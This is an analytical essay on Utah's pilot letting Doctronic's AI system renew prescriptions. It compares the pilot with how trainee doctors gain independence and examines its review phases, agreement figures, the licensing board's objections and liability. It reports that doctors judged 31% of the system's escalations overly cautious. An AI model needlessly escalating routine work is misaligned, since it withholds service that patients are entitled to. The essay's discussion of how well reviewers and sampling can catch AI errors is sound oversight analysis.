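The same trainee may be at level 4 for admitting patients and level 2 for inserting a chest tube. Grading by unit of work suits the clinic's problem well, because renewing a prescription requires reading dates in records, asking the patient the right questions and knowing when to call someone, as well as understanding contraindication.

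Supervisors rely on more than test scores. Tara Kennedy and colleagues (2008) observed and interviewed doctors in teaching hospitals to learn how they decide whether a trainee is ready to work independently. Besides knowledge and skill, the doctors looked for truthfulness, conscientiousness and awareness of one's limits. Ten Cate and H. Carrie Chen later drew up a similar list: capability, reliability, integrity, humility and agency (taking the initiative).

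These qualities explain why a modest trainee can be safer than a brilliant one. One trainee might handle 95 of 100 cases correctly alone and ask for help with the other five, while another gets 98 right and makes two confident mistakes that nobody notices. Most supervisors would rather leave the first one alone at night, even though the second would score higher on an exam.

The supervisors in Kennedy's study double-checked some findings, but they also judged trainees by how they presented a case. A trainee who gives the relevant facts in a sensible order and anticipates the next question has usually thought about the patient. The same evidence would mislead supervisors about a language model, which can give an orderly presentation even when it has missed something. They would have to rely more on double-checking its findings.

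The form of the question affects how well assessors agree. Jennifer Weller and colleagues (2014) analyzed 338 assessments in which supervising anesthetists scored a trainee on a conventional scale and also said how closely the trainee needed supervision on that case. The supervision judgments were much more reliable and better at identifying trainees performing below expectations. In surgery, Brian George and colleagues (2014) tested a four-level scale for how much guidance a trainee received. Raters agreed closely on a small set of recorded operations, with an intraclass correlation of about 0.90. But it is easier to agree on how much help a trainee needed in a past case than on how much they will need in future cases, and the decision to let them work alone depends on their future need.

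### How Utah's pilot works

Utah lets its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy suspend certain rules for a company while the state tests the company's product. The state's agreement with Doctronic, a telehealth company, covers renewals of about 190 drugs, including propranolol, albuterol inhalers for asthma, and timolol eye drops. The AI system may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

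The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which, despite its title, was signed on October 23 and 24, 2025. A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The system checks the prescription against pharmacy records in Surescripts, a national network, then asks about her condition, side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent medical events. If renewal seems appropriate, a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days goes to her pharmacy. A doctor takes over if the case is complex, the information conflicts, or the patient or pharmacist asks for one.

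A woman who has developed asthma since her last propranolol renewal might not mention it. Her pharmacy record may still show a prescription for an albuterol inhaler, and a system that understood contraindication would ask why she has it.

The doctors' checks become lighter as the number of patients grows:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every decision, before the renewal reaches the pharmacy |
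| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterward |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus the escalated cases every quarter |

Published accounts differ on the first row. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes a review of the first 250 renewals in each drug class, but the agreement clearly counts the first 250 patients overall. The formulary, the list of permitted drugs, has at least nine classes, so Dinsmore's version would require at least 2,250 reviews. A separate Utah pilot, run by the company Legion Health, does count requests rather than patients, and its first stage covers 250 of them, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

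If each of Doctronic's first 250 patients renewed one drug and the requests were spread evenly, doctors would see fewer than two cases for each drug. Even with no failures in those 250 cases, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1.2% by the rule of three, and there would be almost no evidence about any particular drug.

The sampling in phase three would catch some problems, but slowly. If the system processed 10,000 renewals a year and made ten dangerous errors, a 5% random sample would have about a 40% chance of including at least one, and a 10% sample would have about a 65% chance. These figures assume that the reviewing doctor recognizes the error.

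### The first five months

News coverage gives at least three figures for how often doctors agree with the system. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) repeats the highest, an earlier statement by the state that Doctronic's recommendations matched those of doctors more than 99% of the time. That figure predates the pilot. In the agreement, Doctronic cites a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits in which the system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases and its top diagnosis matched in 81%. The company's two founders were among its authors, and urgent care is a different task from renewing a drug someone has taken for years.

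The other two figures come from the pilot. The state published the pilot's first five months of results in May, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the fullest account of them. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a doctor. The first doctor to review a recommended renewal agreed with it 91% of the time and otherwise asked for more information, such as lab results. A second doctor then reviewed the disputed cases. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one doctor found renewal appropriate.

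The 91% is the better measure of agreement with a doctor. The 97% comes from a lenient rule: a second doctor reviewed only the recommendations that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If two doctors each approved 91% of renewals at random, more than 99% of renewals would get at least one approval.

The doctors agreed with 69% of the escalations and considered the other 31% overly cautious. If "overly cautious" means that the doctor would have renewed the drug, the results work out as follows for every 100 requests:

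| System's decision | First doctor would renew | First doctor wanted more than a routine renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend renewal (72) | 65.5 | 6.5 |
| Escalate (28) | 8.7 | 19.3 |

The system and the first doctor agreed on about 85 of the 100. A program that renewed everything would have agreed with the doctors on 74, so the raw agreement rate overstates how much the system contributed. Kappa, which corrects for this, is about 0.61, which is respectable compared with the figures for capacity judgments. The right-hand column, which matters most for safety, covers the roughly 26 requests that the first doctor thought needed more than a routine renewal. The system escalated 19 of these, or about three-quarters. If we exclude the cases in which the second doctor agreed with the system, the share rises to about 90%.

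These numbers could be too favorable, because Doctronic's own doctors did the reviews and were judging a recommendation already in front of them. *The Clinician's Veto*, the survey of prescribers by LaRocco and colleagues, cites a large literature on automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong. The numbers could also be too harsh, because a doctor who asks for one more lab result hasn't found that the renewal was dangerous.

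About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's web page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had told the state that it rated the risk in each disputed case as none, minor, or minor to moderate. An outside team that deliberately attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the state thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

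### The licensing board's objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had begun. In a letter of April 20, the board asked the state to suspend the program immediately. Its members argued that a refill is a clinical decision that requires adjusting doses and checking for side effects, new interactions and contraindications. A patient who keeps renewing a prescription without an assessment may stay on an outdated treatment for years.

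State officials refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), they noted that 11 of the 14 board members had signed, that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, and that a licensed doctor was still approving every renewal. The officials could also change or cancel the pilot at any time. The doctors' approval is a good answer to fears about phase one, but it doesn't address the board's objection to letting the system renew drugs alone later.

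Two weeks later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy dealt with the harder question in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). Critics had pointed out that the system sees a list of filled prescriptions instead of a full medical record, which might contain kidney tests, a recent pregnancy or a new diagnosis. The office conceded that missing information matters most in the care of chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers.

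Its defense was that ordinary care often falls short of the same standard. Busy practices approve refills with little individual review, telehealth doctors renew drugs for patients they have never met, and Utah pharmacists may give an emergency refill based on the pharmacy's records alone. About 22% of adults in the state have no primary care provider. The memo also cites an estimate that links about 125,000 American deaths a year to people not taking their medicines as prescribed, so refusing or delaying a renewal can also harm patients.

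This comparison is fair up to a point, since the clinic's pass mark also depends on what happens to a patient when the system doesn't act. But even according to the memo, the emergency doctor can examine the patient and the local pharmacist may remember her. A chatbot has neither advantage. According to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026), the board's chair, Alan Smith, warned at its May meeting that a patient may leave out part of her history, on purpose or by accident, and that the AI is only as good as the information it gets.

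The office decided against requiring access to medical records. It recommended instead that Doctronic urge patients to share them or have a free telehealth visit, and record the reasons when they decline. It also proposed different conditions for different drugs:

- Flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, should come off the list, along with similar drugs.
- Before renewing certain drugs that prevent blood clots, the system should ask about bleeding, recent painkillers and planned procedures, and any worrying answer should send the case to a doctor. These patients should also see a doctor around day 90 and have regular reviews after that.
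- The system should never renew a short course of steroids by itself.
- Patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, should have a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill.

These changes are the most promising part of the scheme. They replace one permission for 190 drugs with several narrower ones, which require more evidence or supervision where a mistake would be worse. But the changes were made because pharmacists and doctors objected to particular drugs. No result from the pilot had shown that the system handled flecainide badly.

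Other doctors continued to press for oversight, including the American College of Physicians (2026), which wrote to the board in June. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, thinks the pilot deserves serious analysis instead of outright dismissal. But she worries that patients would lose an occasion for preventive care (Stanford FSI, *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*). Doctors use an expiring prescription to get people to come in (Stanford Law School, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, 2026). Even a correct renewal could mean that nobody measures the patient's blood pressure that year.

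Seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one. By then, the state had started an independent review of the data and formed a working group with the board. Fierce describes the second phase as a check on 10% of cases, but the agreement requires doctors to review every decision for the next 1,000 patients.

The experiment has since grown. In *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* on October 9, Bruce (2026) listed pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI alongside Doctronic's, and reported that the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health had joined. In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the board, the State of Utah asks for help with about 40 further proposals.

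### What Utah grades

Doctronic's permission depends mainly on how often its system agrees with doctors. The company's agreement with the state lists three benchmarks for phase one: the share of requests the system approves, its rate of agreement with doctors, and the technical success of the renewals. It doesn't set a required level for any of them. State officials have said only that the system must show "consistent safety" before it moves to the next phase.

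Agreement is a reasonable place to start because it can be measured immediately, while harm may take months to appear. According to the state's slides, reviewers also agree with the AI as often as they agree with one another. That is encouraging, but some disagreements are more dangerous than others, even if they are equally frequent. For example, two doctors might differ on nine renewals in 100 because one prefers newer lab results, while a system might differ from both on nine, including three where it overlooked a pregnancy. Doctronic's risk ratings of the disputed cases are some evidence that its system isn't making such errors, but the independent review should check the ratings because the company was assessing its own system.

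Agreement also can't reveal a mistake that the doctor shares. The reviewers judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered. If the system never asks about asthma and the patient never mentions it, the doctor approves the propranolol too, and the case counts as a success. An occasional interview of the same patient by a doctor who hadn't seen the system's questions would be a much better test.

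At the launch, the Utah Department of Commerce promised in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) to track safety, costs and whether patients keep taking their drugs. After three months, the state had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. It will also need a comparison group, such as similar patients who renew through their usual doctor, to tell whether the system caused any change.

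Nobody in the pilot tests understanding separately. The closest they come is having reviewers assess how well the system takes a history, checks for interactions and reasons about symptoms. If the state published these assessments separately from the agreement rate, they could reveal sound decisions made for bad reasons. The state could also test the system on invented patients, such as a propranolol user with a new inhaler on her record, to see whether it asks the right question. With only 250 real patients and 190 drugs, most dangerous combinations will never come up.

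### Other ways to stage authority

Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, propose a more cautious sequence. They would keep fixed clinical rules at the center of the system and add a language model that checks the rules' output against what is happening to the patient. The model would gain authority in three steps, first only flagging problems, then making recommendations that people review, and finally taking part directly in a few well-defined tasks under continued supervision.

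| Amount of independence | Trainee doctor | Zabolotnii and colleagues | Doctronic in Utah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches without acting | Level 1 | Monitoring and alerts | No such phase |
| Acts only with close checks | Level 2 | Reviewed recommendations | Phase one |
| Acts, with help or review soon after | Level 3 | Limited direct action | Phase two |
| Acts alone, with distant oversight | Level 4 | Not proposed | Phase three |

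The rows match only roughly, but they show that Utah's plan starts at a later stage and goes further. A silent first stage would have taken little effort. Before any patient used the system, it could have processed a few thousand old requests with the doctors' decisions hidden from it.

Zabolotnii and colleagues also warn that a system that raises too many false alarms overloads its reviewers, so they suggest passing doubtful cases to a stronger model first and to a person only if the doubt remains. Doctronic's agreement likewise has a language model review every patient interaction. Ten Cate's scheme allows people to supervise others only at its highest level. By that standard, a reviewing model should have to pass tests at least as hard as those for the model it reviews, especially since both may miss the same errors.

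Their proposal, like Utah's, doesn't specify how large each step should be. A model moves up after "sufficient confirmation of reliability" or convincing evidence of safe and stable behavior, but a clinic would still have to turn those phrases into pass marks and numbers of cases.

Prescribers want the stopping rule to depend on the individual case. In the survey by LaRocco and colleagues, fewer than a quarter supported AI refills without a clinician's approval, even for low-risk drugs and simple patients, and 67.4% said they would not permit AI prescribing at all without a calibrated way to hand over uncertain cases. They rated safety relative to a system that never hands over a case, giving 3.71 out of 5 to a system with a calibrated mechanism and 2.06 to one with a badly calibrated mechanism. The lower rating is below the middle of the scale, so clinicians apparently consider a badly calibrated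 mechanism less safe than none.

Their preferences also depended on why the system was uncertain. When the evidence supported several treatments, 71.0% wanted to see the options side by side. Only 36.9% wanted this when the system had little experience with similar patients, and in that case 46.9% preferred the clinical data without a recommendation. Only 5.3% thought that AI companies should be mainly responsible for setting the confidence threshold.

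LaRocco and colleagues conclude that a system meeting these demands looks more like closely supervised decision support than an autonomous prescriber. That may be too strong, because a system that hands over 28% of requests, as in Utah, could still handle the other 72% alone. The survey also drew mostly on one university's hospital system, and it asked about imagined cases, so opinions may change once clinicians have worked with such a system.

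### What a human license rests on

Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania has called for a licensing framework for clinical AI. He told Perrone that Utah had in effect already given a medical license to something that isn't human. Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and other states have introduced bills to license AI medical services formally. The Utah slides suggest a version of such licensing in which federal regulators would evaluate a system's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing division would enforce standards afterward.

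A doctor's license is much broader than anything Utah has granted an AI system. After a few exams and some years of supervised work, a doctor may legally prescribe thousands of drugs, most of which no examiner asked about. This works tolerably well because doctors tend to make the same few kinds of mistakes, which also makes a keystone possible. Examiners know much less about how AI systems go wrong, so a digital residency would have to cover far more of the work than a human one does.

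Doctors also answer for what they do and can lose their license, income and reputation, which gives them a reason to look at the chart again when they're tired. Threatening a model's license has no such effect, so people have to take responsibility, and in Utah it was initially unclear who would. The agreement preserves patients' right to sue, but it shields the doctor named on a renewal from professional discipline, provided the doctor does nothing else in the case. In its terms of service, Doctronic asserted that it could not be liable for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its May memo, the state proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot.

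Clinicians surveyed by LaRocco and colleagues assigned more responsibility for a bad outcome to companies, regulators and health systems than to the doctor or the patient. When a doctor had reviewed the case, they assigned the doctor less responsibility if the AI had reported high confidence than if it had reported low confidence. Holding the company more responsible than the doctor seems right if the aim is to prevent errors, since the company can fix a fault for every patient at once.

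Finally, a doctor's skills and habits decline slowly enough for periodic checks to catch the change, but a company can change its AI system overnight. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports Mello's warning that vendors may alter a tool substantially after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. Under the Utah agreement, the system is expected to be updated regularly and outcomes can be used in its training, but patients count toward each phase regardless of which version they used.

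Doctronic has already described one such change. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, now that doctors have judged 31% of its escalations overly cautious. The state is not pressing for this, and has said that overcaution is welcome in a new system. After tuning, the system would approve some renewals that it now escalates as doubtful, and its recommendations in those cases are likely to be wrong more often. The 91% figure comes from the system before that change, so the state should have doctors review the newly approved renewals separately, before they reach the pharmacy, even if the pilot has moved on to a later phase.
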